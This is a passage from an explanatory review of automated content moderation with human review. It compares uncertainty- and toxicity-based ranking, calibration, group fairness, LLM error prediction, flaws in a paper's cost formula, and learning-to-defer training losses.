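Toxicity ranking caught up with uncertainty ranking in review efficiency as the review share grew. The models made more wrongful removals than misses, so with enough review slots, toxicity ranking sent most of their errors to reviewers. On the news comments, few of which were toxic, it overtook uncertainty ranking at a review share of about 2%. On the Wikipedia comments, it did so at roughly 10% to 15%, although one of the paper's captions also describes a brief lead at 2%. Uncertainty ranking still had the higher combined AUROC at high review shares.

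The crossover also depended on training, and it disappeared when Kivlichan and colleagues used focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples. The two rankings' performance on the news comments then converged at a review share of about 2%, and ranking by toxicity did not do better.

Large platforms probably operate far below the crossover. In 2023, Facebook had about four million posts a month for each reviewer, so even if each reviewer could handle 10,000 posts a month, they would see only 0.25% of the total.

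The method of estimating uncertainty mattered much less than whether items were ranked by uncertainty or by toxicity. The five methods had similar review efficiency, and their AUROCs on Wikipedia comments before review were all between 0.972 and 0.975. *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers* (2022) also found, on three other datasets, that modeling uncertainty explicitly made only a minor difference compared with using a classifier's ordinary confidence. A platform can therefore get most of the benefit by re-sorting the scores it already has, without running ten models.

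Standard calibration measures were poor predictors of how well a model would choose items for review. Among the models trained without focal loss, the SNGP ensemble had the worst Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and true labels) on Wikipedia comments. Yet it was the best at ranking its errors above its correct decisions.

### What changed on news comments

The table compares plain BERT, trained without focal loss, on the two sets of comments.

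| | Wikipedia | News sites |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that are toxic | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Model accuracy | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of a program that removes nothing | 90.4% | 97.5% |
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.780 |
| How well uncertainty picks out errors (1 is perfect) | 0.405 | 0.358 |

Accuracy rose because toxic comments were rarer on the news sites, even though the model became much worse at telling them from harmless ones. AUROC fell by 0.19. (The paper's text puts the typical fall at about 0.28, but its own table doesn't support that.)

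The usefulness of uncertainty for identifying the model's errors fell less, so it still helped in choosing which items to review. Focal loss raised the AUROC on news comments to about 0.80 but made uncertainty worse at identifying errors. A change that improves a model's decisions can therefore make uncertainty a worse way to choose items for review.

### The simulated reviewer never errs

The experiment simulated human review by replacing the model's decision on each deferred comment with the correct label from the dataset. This overstates how much review would help on a real platform, and it probably favours uncertainty ranking, because comments the model is uncertain about may also be hard for people to judge.

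If reviewers get a share e of the deferred comments wrong, the formula becomes model accuracy + review share × (review efficiency − e). Suppose the model is 92% accurate, reviewers see 5% of comments, and review efficiency is 40% for uncertainty ranking and 10% for toxicity ranking. With perfect reviewers, combined accuracy is 94% for uncertainty ranking and 92.5% for toxicity ranking. If reviewers get 25% of the uncertain comments wrong but only 2% of the obviously toxic ones, combined accuracy falls to 92.75% and 92.4%, and uncertainty ranking's lead shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 0.35.

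Toxicity labels may not be correct, because people often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, treat disagreement as a separate reason for review. Their model predicts both whether a comment is toxic and how much people would disagree about it, and moderators can choose how much predicted disagreement triggers a review. A comment can go to a person even when the model is confident of the majority's view.

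### Uncertainty when errors have different costs

Uncertainty ranking gives a post with a toxicity score p of 0.2 the same priority as one with a score of 0.8, because p(1 − p) is 0.16 for both. But if missing a harmful post has a loss M of 10 and wrongly removing a post has a loss W of 4, the expected loss is 2.0 for keeping the first post and 0.8 for removing the second. It is better to rank posts by the expected loss of the model's best decision, which is the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × W.

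*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested this on 142,658 news-site comments of the same kind. It used a "System One" model, a new type that reads text like a language model but returns a probability or a choice instead of writing an answer. In a small test on 56 comments, the model's AUROC did not differ significantly from that of 13 of 14 leading language models.

Yadav set the penalty for missed harm at 5, for a wrongful removal at 1 and for a review at 0.5, and treated the share of human raters who called a comment toxic as the true probability that it was toxic. The scores below summarise the penalty across all shares of comments sent to review, so lower is better.

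| Ranking | Cost score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.417 |
| Uncertainty, original scores | 0.504 |
| Expected cost of an error, recalibrated scores | 0.505 |
| Predicted disagreement among raters | 0.542 |
| Random | 0.546 |
| Uncertainty, recalibrated scores | 0.554 |

Recalibration made uncertainty ranking slightly worse than a random choice. With these costs, the platform should remove any comment whose probability of being toxic is above about 0.17, so the decisions most worth checking are near that point. A comment with a true probability of 0.5 isn't worth reviewing, because removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review.

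Uncertainty ranking worked on the original scores only by luck. The model was so overconfident that a score of 0.5 meant a true probability of about 0.24, so the most uncertain comments, those scored near 0.5, were close to the right cut-off. With a different cost ratio or a better-calibrated model, they could be further from it.

These results show that p(1 − p) is the wrong score if a platform's operators consider missed harm much worse than a wrongful removal. They don't overturn the 2021 comparison, because Yadav did not test toxicity ranking and Kivlichan and colleagues gave both kinds of error the same weight.

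Newer models also vary widely in how well their confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two System One models, Jev and Laya, on 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky. Both models received five similar posts with their correct labels before each decision.

| | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 86.7% | 66.0% |
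| Share of posts with confidence of at least 0.8 | 71.9% | 19.2% |
| Accuracy on those posts | 94.3% | 63.4% |

These figures imply that if a platform deferred all of Jev's less confident decisions to perfect reviewers, review efficiency would be about 33%, compared with 13% for a random choice, and combined accuracy would be about 96%. Laya's review efficiency would also be about 33%, but a random choice would achieve 34%, so its confidence does not help in choosing what to review. Jev's confidence also helped on two other collections of posts, though less. On one, a set of tweets, its accuracy was 85.5% on confident decisions, compared with 73.5% overall.

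### Why some groups benefit less

Deferral can greatly reduce the average error rate but reduce it only slightly for particular groups. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 comments that mention no identity group, and 25 on 100 comments that mention one. The platform defers the fifth of each set on which the model is least confident.

In the first set, the model's confidence is usually low when it is wrong, so 40 of the 50 mistakes go to reviewers. The error rate on the comments it still decides falls from 5% to 1.25%. In the second set, the model has learned to treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity, and its confidence is high when it is wrong. Only 5 of the 25 mistakes go to reviewers, and the error rate on the remaining comments stays at 25%. The gap between the two sets' error rates grows from 20 percentage points to almost 24.

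Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), which they summarise in an article for the Stanford AI Lab. They tested selective classification, which lets a model abstain when it is unsure, on five datasets, including the news-site comments that Kivlichan and colleagues used. In each dataset, models tend to rely on a misleading clue, such as the mention of an identity group in a comment.

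Average accuracy rose reliably as the models abstained more. On the comments, accuracy for the worst-off group sometimes fell, and it never rose by more than 10 points until the models were deciding so few comments that the results became noisy. When the task was to identify hair colour in a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-off group fell.

Jones and colleagues also showed that, for a broad family of distributions including the bell curve, abstaining raises accuracy for a group if the model is right about that group at least half the time. If the model is usually wrong about the group, abstaining lowers accuracy, because removing the uncertain decisions leaves mostly confident mistakes.

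These results cover only the decisions that the model keeps. If reviewers decide every deferred item correctly, deferral can't increase any group's total number of errors. In the example above, total error rates would fall from 5% to 1% for the first set and from 25% to 20% for the second, but the second set's rate would rise from five to 20 times the first's.

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) repeated the test with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 20,000 news-site comments. Deferring 30% of the comments lowered the overall error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. The table shows how much higher the error rate was for comments that mentioned certain groups than for those that mentioned none.

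| Comments mentioning | No deferral | 30% deferred |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 19.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Muslims | 9.3 points | 3.7 points |
| Men | 5.1 points | −0.3 points |
| Women | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |

All four gaps shrank in percentage points, which is better than the pattern Jones and colleagues warned about. But decisions on comments that mentioned white people were still wrong more than 11% of the time, at least 15 times the overall rate. The test included only 276 of these comments, so the exact figures are uncertain. The groups are also defined by whom a comment mentions, not by who wrote it.

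One harmless comment that described a man's skin as white got a toxicity score of 0.91. Uncertainty ranking would put it far down the review list, and a platform with an upper threshold of 0.9 would remove it without review. To find mistakes like this, the platform needs appeals or human review of a random sample of the model's confident decisions.

### Training models to be fairer before they defer

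Jones and colleagues had the most success with models that were already about equally accurate for each group, where abstaining improved accuracy at about the same rate for every group. They trained these models with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which concentrates on the group where the model currently does worst. Group DRO requires someone to decide in advance which groups matter and to label every training example by group.

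Group DRO failed in Surana's test. The model made errors more often as it deferred more, because its confidence no longer matched its accuracy. But the training had not equalized accuracy across groups, since the error rate was still 20.5 points higher for comments about white people than for comments that mentioned no group. The test therefore shows that group DRO can fail, but it does not show that deferral is unfair when accuracy is equal.

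A simpler method gives more weight to rare groups during training. It made the model better at ranking harmless comments about each group below toxic comments on other subjects. But it also gave 3.8% of the harmless comments about white people a toxicity score above 0.99, compared with none for the ordinary model. Those comments would be removed even with a removal threshold of 0.99.

*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proposes training models to meet a condition called sufficiency, which roughly means that a given score should correspond to the same chance of a violation regardless of which group a comment is about. The paper proves that this condition can ensure that abstaining improves performance for every group. Surana's ordinary model was far from meeting it. Its average calibration error was 1.3 percentage points across all comments, but 8.7 points for comments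 about white people and 14.4 points for comments about Jewish people.

A model's confidence can also be too low for a particular group. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) measured the uncertainty of 11 models on messages labelled by women and by non-white annotators. Some of the models predicted minority annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence. Ranking by uncertainty would send many such posts to reviewers, who could only confirm that the model was right. If the platform hides posts awaiting review, the people who wrote them would lose visibility for no reason.

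## Predicting when a language model's decision is wrong

Uncertainty ranking uses one number per post, so it fails when the model is confident and wrong. Language models provide other clues. They assign a probability to each possible answer, and their output can include a confidence rating and a note that the post lacks context or that the policy doesn't cover it. Bachar and colleagues trained a second model to combine these clues and estimate the chance that the first model's decision is right. If the estimate is too low, the system defers the post to a person.

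### From an answer to a predicted error

Most of the researchers work at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable content. Their system gives a language model a post and the definition of a category, such as hate, and asks whether the post belongs in it. It then works in five steps:

1. The model answers with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the definition is.
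2. The system records the probability that the model gave to each digit.
3. The model states its confidence from 0 to 100 and picks a band from "very low" to "very high".
4. If the answer was 2 or 3, the system records a flag and asks again, this time accepting only yes or no.
5. The second model uses all of this to estimate the chance that the yes-or-no decision is right.

Limiting the answer to a single digit makes the probabilities easy to read. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it could answer freely, the probability of a "yes" would be split among many phrasings.

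A confidence threshold uses only the highest probability. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% on two posts. On the first, it gives "no" 25% and the two inconclusive answers 4% and 1%. On the second, it gives each of the other three answers 10%. The gap between the top two answers is smaller on the first post, at 45 points against 60. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, is higher on the second, at 1.36 bits against 1.11. In practice these measures rarely differ so much. Inconclusive answers made up less than 5% of the data, and when all the probability is on "yes" and "no", the three measures rank posts in the same order.

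The stated confidence can be low even when the chosen digit has a high probability. Leaving out the stated confidence raised the system's reported costs by roughly 5% to 15%. The flags are meant to catch posts where the model would be confident but lacks what it needs to decide, such as a video with no transcript, or a post about vaping when the drugs policy doesn't mention it. The flags also help with routing, since a post with missing evidence goes to a senior reviewer and an unclear definition goes back to the people who write the policy.

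The second model is a ridge regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. It penalises large weights, which keeps it stable when several inputs measure nearly the same thing. The researchers trained it on about 3,500 decisions on text and 800 on video, each marked right or wrong, then used held-out decisions to choose the threshold for deferring.

### Gains on text, mixed results on video

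The text test used a public OpenAI collection of 1,680 English passages, labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The video test used 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, with their thumbnails and transcripts. Its categories were death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and content for or about children. The researchers ran nine language models on the videos but seven on the text, because they could not reliably parse Llama 3.2 11B's answers and lacked the computing power for Qwen3-32B.

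The table gives each method's AUROC for separating wrong decisions from right ones (0.5 is chance). "Single score" is the best of the three probability measures.

| Model | Text: single score | Text: second model | Video: single score | Video: second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
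| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On text, the second model improved the ranking for every language model, though hardly at all for GPT-4o. The biggest gain was for GPT-4o mini, whose deferrals fell from 331 to 148 out of about 900 decisions. On video, the ranking improved for only three of the nine models, and the three open models (the two Qwens and Llama) gained nothing. Each video test contained 45 errors, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

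For the three open models on video, the paper also lists the same costs and numbers of deferrals for two methods, the second model and the gap between the top two answers. The other scores for these methods differ, so one set of the matching figures is probably a copying mistake.

The researchers removed many correct decisions so that errors made up about 15% of each test set. On a platform where the language model makes mistakes less often than that, a smaller share of the deferred decisions would be wrong, so reviewers would correct fewer errors for the same number of reviews.

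### The savings count caught errors twice

For GPT-4o mini on text, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with the second model, $132 with the best single score and $127 if the platform trusts every decision. They calculate the cost of a deferral method as:

cost = E × missed errors + R × reviews − E × caught errors

Here E is the price of an error and R the price of a review, which they set at about 0.64 of an error. The last term makes the formula count the benefit of catching an error twice. A caught error is already left out of the missed errors, and the formula then subtracts its price as well. Suppose a model makes one wrong decision, an error costs $0.94 and a review costs $0.60. Deferring the decision costs the platform $0.60, but the formula gives −$0.34, which would mean the platform made money by making an error and catching it.

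The paper's own figures are enough to work out the plain cost, although it does not report one. There are 135 errors in the text test, so $127 for trusting everything means $0.94 per error and about $0.60 per review. The number of caught errors then follows from the reported cost and the number of reviews:

| GPT-4o mini on text | Trust everything | Best single score | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
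| Reviews | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 103 | 95 |
| Errors missed | 135 | 32 | 40 |
| Reported cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Plain cost | $127 | $229 | $127 |

With the second model, the platform pays about $38 for the missed errors and $89 for the reviews. The formula's extra credit for the 95 caught errors is also $89, so it cancels the cost of the reviews and leaves $38. No method could cost so little at these prices, because even a perfect one, which deferred only the 135 errors, would cost $81 in reviews.

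An earlier version of the paper gives 150 errors instead of 135. With 150 errors, the figures would be $0.85 per error, $0.54 per review and a plain cost of about $123, which is still close to the cost of trusting everything. For the other six language models on text, the plain cost with the second model is between about $133 and $170. On video it is between $42 and $64, compared with $42 for trusting everything. At these prices, deferral usually loses money and otherwise saves almost nothing.

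The second model was still much better than the single score at choosing which decisions to defer, catching nearly as many of GPT-4o mini's errors with fewer than half the reviews. It didn't save money because a review costs 64% as much as an error, so reviews break even only if at least 64% of the deferred decisions are wrong. Of the 148 decisions the second model deferred, 95 were wrong, almost exactly 64%. Of those deferred using the single score, 31% were wrong.

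If an error were eight times as bad as a review, the total loss from errors and reviews would equal 135 errors when trusting every model decision, 73 when using the single score and 59 when using the second model. Choosing better which items to review would then make a large difference. This is roughly the situation of a platform that considers an error far more harmful than paying someone for a few minutes of review.

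The double credit also lowers the system's threshold for deferring a decision. With plain costs, the system should defer when the chance of error is above 64%. With the formula, it defers when the chance is above 32%, which includes many decisions that are more likely right than wrong. A threshold chosen with plain costs would defer fewer posts and might save some money even at the original prices.

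The earlier version of the paper by Bachar and colleagues also tests other weights for a review. The total cost for GPT-4o mini on text is 78 when a review counts as 0.4 of an error, 38 at 0.64 and 178 at 0.9. Because the paper keeps the threshold fixed, a higher weight can only raise the total. The formula therefore can't produce the fall from 78 to 38, and the test does not show that the savings hold at other weights.

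Finally, the formula treats all errors as equally bad, even though a wrong "yes" removes acceptable content and a wrong "no" leaves harmful content up. The model's answer is available before the system acts on it, so the system could easily use a separate threshold for each answer.

### Good calibration, poor choices

Confidence is much more useful for choosing which items people should review with some language models than with others. *Safety-Flag* tested six general-purpose language models and four models built for moderation on the same set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The items come from seven public benchmarks, which include disguised harmful requests and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

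The table shows the results for the general-purpose models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column, calculated from the benchmark's published error rates, shows the share of a model's errors a platform would find by reviewing the fifth of items on which the model is least confident. A random fifth would contain 20% of the errors.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | Errors in the least confident fifth |
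|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 34% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 25% |

OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B are about equally well calibrated, but reviewing the fifth of items where each model is least confident finds twice as large a share of Qwen's errors as of OLMo's. Temperature scaling would not help OLMo, because it leaves the items in the same order of confidence.

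The benchmark also compared signals of confidence. For all six models, the probability the model gave its chosen answer was the best guide to which decisions were wrong. Stated confidence was better calibrated but worse at ranking errors. Asking the same question five times and counting how often the answers agreed was worse than stated confidence for five of the six models, and no better for the sixth.

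Most of these models make one kind of error much more often than the other, which a confidence score alone doesn't reveal. GPT-4.1 mini, which both studies tested, missed 25% of the harmful items in *Safety-Flag* and flagged 6% of the harmless ones. On that balanced test, about 21% of its decisions to leave an item alone were wrong, compared with 7% of its decisions to flag one. The model's answer therefore helps predict whether it is right. But none of the inputs that Bachar and colleagues list for their second model records whether the first model answered yes or no, and adding this would require no extra resources.

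Models built for moderation, often called guard models, flagged fewer harmless items than general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* (4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33%), but some missed many harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50%. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. Even the best-calibrated ones had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 14 percentage points on users' requests and 11 on chatbots' replies.

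### Reasoning before answering

Bachar and colleagues also had the language models write out three steps of reasoning before answering. This made the models more confident and worsened their calibration, though the researchers give no figures. They left these runs out of their results and advise against the technique for this purpose. The models probably became more confident because the final digit follows from the reasoning they have just written. After writing three sentences arguing that a post is hateful, a model is almost certain to answer "yes", however weak the argument.

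A model trained to reason may be better calibrated. *Safety-Flag* included a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. This version flagged 17% of harmless items, compared with 85% for the original model, and its calibration error was 0.109, compared with 0.368. The original model was wrong so often that much of the improvement in calibration may come from better decisions, and this is only one pair of models.

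Reasoning models can also be harder to monitor in this way. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.4 mini hides the probabilities of the model's answers, so only the model's stated confidence is available. For most models on text, removing the probabilities reduced the performance of Bachar and colleagues' system more than removing any other kind of input.

### When two versions of a post get different decisions

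A model's decision can also change for reasons unrelated to the post's meaning. When *Safety-Flag* swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma-2-9B went from missing 6% of immoral actions in one set of questions to missing 46%. Running the model twice, with an irrelevant detail changed the second time, can reveal this problem, which a confidence score from a single run can't.

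In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) applied this idea to code-mixed posts, which combine two languages in the same sentence. They took English texts labelled as hateful or harmless and generated versions that mixed Tamil and English. After they removed about a quarter of the results for poor quality or changed meaning, they had 3,017 test posts in both forms.

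Their detector was a multilingual version of BERT trained on the English texts. It allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and deferred the rest. The researchers chose these thresholds on English posts to minimize reviews while allowing no more than 5% of hateful posts and flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones.

The detector's decision changed for 26.5% of posts when their language changed. For example, it allowed the harmless sentence "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed-language version, so its score must have risen from below 0.031 to above 0.80. The system would have acted on either score without asking a person, so only comparing the two versions reveals that something is wrong.

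Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues then tried a simple rule, which defers a post whenever its two versions get different decisions. They compared it with a single confidence threshold, also chosen on English posts:

| | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts, two thresholds | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Mixed posts, two thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
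| Mixed posts, confidence threshold | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Mixed posts, defer on disagreement | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

Some of the improvement is automatic. The system acts alone only when both versions lead to the same decision, so it can't make more mistakes than it would with either version by itself. The comparison with the confidence threshold is more informative. Deferring on disagreement needed fewer reviews and let through fewer hateful posts than the threshold did, but it flagged more harmless ones. The extra flags could matter more than the other two differences on a real platform, because harmless posts vastly outnumber hateful ones there.

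The experiment also had a perfect second version of each post, because the English text was the original. A platform would have only the mixed version and would need to translate it. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues did not measure the cost of translation or how many errors it would add. A platform with a good translator could instead moderate only the translation. If the detector did as well on translations as on the English originals, reviewers would see 13.8% of posts instead of 35.5%, though more hateful posts would get through.

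All of these methods defer mixed-language posts more often than the two thresholds defer English posts. If a platform hides or delays posts during review, people who write in two languages would wait more often than people who write only in English.

### When differently instructed models disagree

A platform can also leave the post unchanged and vary the model's instructions. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave 1,000 comments to five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano. They told each copy to focus on a different concern: preventing harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove each comment and explained why.

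The copies split three to two on 762 of the comments, so a platform that deferred every split would send most of the comments to reviewers. Wawer and Chudziak narrowed down the splits by measuring how similar the five explanations were. In 127 of the splits, the copies gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions. One comment accused an unnamed group of having "lost touch with reality" and destroying what others had built. The copies' explanations cited the same degrading language and political context, but the copies focused on harm and community norms removed the comment, while those focused on free expression and the law kept it.

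The researchers tried to predict which comments the human labellers had disagreed about most. Combining the copies' decisions with the similarity of their explanations gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in votes alone and 0.61 for one copy's stated confidence. When all five copies had the same instructions, the combined method no longer did better than measuring only how much the explanations differed. This fits the *Safety-Flag* result that asking the same question repeatedly adds little.

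The method needs five answers for every comment, which is expensive at the scale of a large platform. Unlike the other methods, it predicts whether people will disagree about a comment. They may disagree because their values differ, the policy is vague or they lack the rest of the conversation, and Wawer and Chudziak point out that their method can't tell these reasons apart. They did not test whether the model's decisions on those comments were wrong, so the result doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers would correct.

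## Training the model around its reviewer

The methods so far send people the items that the model is likely to get wrong. This helps only if the person is more likely to get them right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that screens for melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so a confidence threshold sends them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patients would be better off with the model's answer.

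A post can contain slang that confuses the model and that the reviewer doesn't know either. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains a system on reviewers' past decisions as well as on correct labels, so that it can account for the reviewer's weaknesses.

### Replacing a fixed penalty with the reviewer's errors

Earlier methods, which go back to Chow, apply a fixed penalty each time the model declines to decide an item. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the loss from the reviewer's decision on the item. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the reviewer does equally well on every item. A confidence threshold is therefore good enough for a reviewer who is right about 95% of posts of every kind. Learning to defer can improve on a threshold only when the reviewer is better at some kinds of post than others.

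They tested the idea on two datasets, one on whether criminal defendants would reoffend and one on patients' health. They had no records of decisions by real judges or doctors, so they trained a second model, with extra information, to stand in for them. In one test they made this stand-in unreliable by reversing its decisions 30% of the time for one group (younger defendants or male patients), which left it less accurate overall than the first model.

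The trained system deferred less often on the unreliable group and more often on the other. At every deferral rate, it was more accurate than a system trained with a fixed penalty, and its best versions beat both the first model and the stand-in. A reviewer who is worse than the model on average can still improve the results if the system consults them only where they are strong.

### The combined loss and the best rule

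Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the idea in the form that most later work uses. The system has two parts. The classifier, h, chooses a label for each post, such as "remove" or "keep". The rejector, r, is 0 if the classifier's label stands and 1 if a reviewer decides. If y is the correct label and m is the reviewer's decision, the combined loss for one post is:

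loss = (1 − r) × [h ≠ y] + r × [m ≠ y]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The loss counts mistakes in the final decisions, whether they came from the classifier or the reviewer. It ignores any mistake the classifier would have made on a deferred post.

The rule that minimises this loss is to defer a post when the reviewer's chance of being correct is at least as high as the model's. These three posts are invented:

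| Post | Model's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Confidence threshold of 80% | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sarcastic reply | 60% | 90% | Defer | Defer |
| B: slang the reviewer doesn't know | 60% | 50% | Defer | Model decides |
| C: common insult | 90% | 97% | Model decides | Defer |

The threshold results in 0.70 expected mistakes on the three posts (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1), and the best rule results in 0.53 (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.03). Sending all three posts to the reviewer would result in 0.63, so in this example the threshold is worse than having no model.

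This version of the rule assigns no penalty to a review. If a review carries a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the reviewer's chance of being right has to be at least 10 percentage points higher than the model's, and post C is no longer worth deferring. The gap between the two chances can also be used to rank posts when reviewers are scarce. Post A comes first with a gain of 30 points, C second with 7, and B last with a loss of 10. Ranking by uncertainty would tie A and B for first.

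The reviewer's errors also change the two thresholds from the earlier cost example, in which missed harm cost 10, a wrongful removal 4 and a review 0.5. With a perfect reviewer, the platform deferred posts whose probability p of breaking a rule was between 0.05 and 0.875. If the reviewer instead misses 20% of violations and wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts, deferring costs 0.5 + p × 0.2 × 10 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 4, or 0.7 + 1.8p. The platform should then defer only posts with p between about 0.09 and 0.57. The upper threshold changes more because posts with a high p are more likely to be violations, and the reviewer leaves a fifth of violations up.

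### Deferral as an extra answer

A system can't learn directly from the combined loss. Training changes a model's weights in tiny steps, and most of them don't change any decision, so the number of mistakes usually stays the same and can't show which direction is better. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that falls as the decisions improve.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more answer that the model can give. A moderation model would have three outputs, for "remove", "keep" and "defer", which add up to 1. The loss on one training post is:

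surrogate loss = −log(output for the correct label) − [m = y] × log(output for "defer")

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. The second applies only to posts that the reviewer judged correctly and pushes the "defer" output up. After training, the system takes whichever answer has the highest output. This requires adding one output to an existing model and changing a few lines of training code.

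An example with ideal outputs shows why this works. Suppose post A has a 60% chance of breaking a rule and a 40% chance of being harmless, and the reviewer has a 90% chance of judging it correctly. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.9, gives outputs of 0.32 for "remove", 0.21 for "keep" and 0.47 for "defer". The system defers because that output is the largest. Post B is just as likely to break a rule, but the reviewer has only a 50% chance of judging it correctly. The sum is now 1.5 and the outputs are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the system removes the post.

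Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the same decisions as the best rule. The proof assumes that training can choose from every possible function. A real model can represent only some functions and learns from limited data, so consistency doesn't guarantee good decisions in practice.

The "defer" output is also a poor measure of the reviewer's reliability. In theory, dividing it by one minus itself gives the reviewer's chance of being right, which for post A is 0.474 / 0.526, or 90%. But nothing in training keeps the output below 0.5, and an output of 0.6 would imply a chance of 150%. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) found estimates above 100% for 39.4% of the images in one test. The system may still defer the right items, but a platform can't use such a number to decide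 whether a review is worth its cost. The paper's alternative method treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no question. It cut the average calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01%, and its loss is also consistent.

### When a separately trained classifier fails

Mozannar and Sontag describe a case in which training the classifier in the usual way and adding the rejector later works poorly. The data contain two groups, and the reviewer is always right about the larger one. The classifier can only separate labels with a straight line, which would work well for the smaller group but not for the larger. Training it on all the data to minimize average error produces a line that fits neither group. If the classifier and rejector are trained together, the larger group can be left to the reviewer and the line can be fitted to the smaller one.

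A platform might have 6,000 ironic posts, which reviewers always judge correctly, and 4,000 scam adverts. A simple classifier trained on all 10,000 classifies about 75% of each kind correctly. Even if the rejector sends every ironic post to reviewers, the classifier makes about 1,000 mistakes on the adverts. A classifier trained to focus on the adverts might classify about 98% of them correctly and make about 80 mistakes, with the same number of reviews.

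In Mozannar and Sontag's simulations of this kind of problem, joint training was 6.39 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06) than training the classifier separately and then comparing its confidence with the reviewer's. They got this gain only when they did not train the model on the correct label for items the reviewer got right. With the original, consistent loss, the advantage disappeared because the simple model still fitted items that it should have left to the reviewer.

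Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, designed a loss to fix this. Apart from a constant factor, it is:

−log(output for the correct label + [m = y] × output for "defer")

When the reviewer is right, the model can lower this loss equally well by choosing the correct label or by deferring, so it doesn't have to learn both. On simulated data that a straight-line classifier and rejector could split perfectly, the new loss reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the 2020 loss and 88.2% for a plain confidence threshold. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their loss was also consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is, so a team can get both guarantees from one loss.

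A classifier that specialises may do badly on the posts it leaves to reviewers. If no reviewer is free, its decisions on those posts could be worse than an ordinary classifier's. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding a second term to the loss that makes the classifier learn every label to some extent.

A model on a large platform also has little room to specialise. By the earlier estimate, Facebook's reviewers could see about 0.25% of posts, so the model has to decide the other 99.75% and can't neglect any common kind of post, even a kind that reviewers judge well. Joint training makes more sense for a small forum, or for a specialised queue in which people decide a large share of the items.

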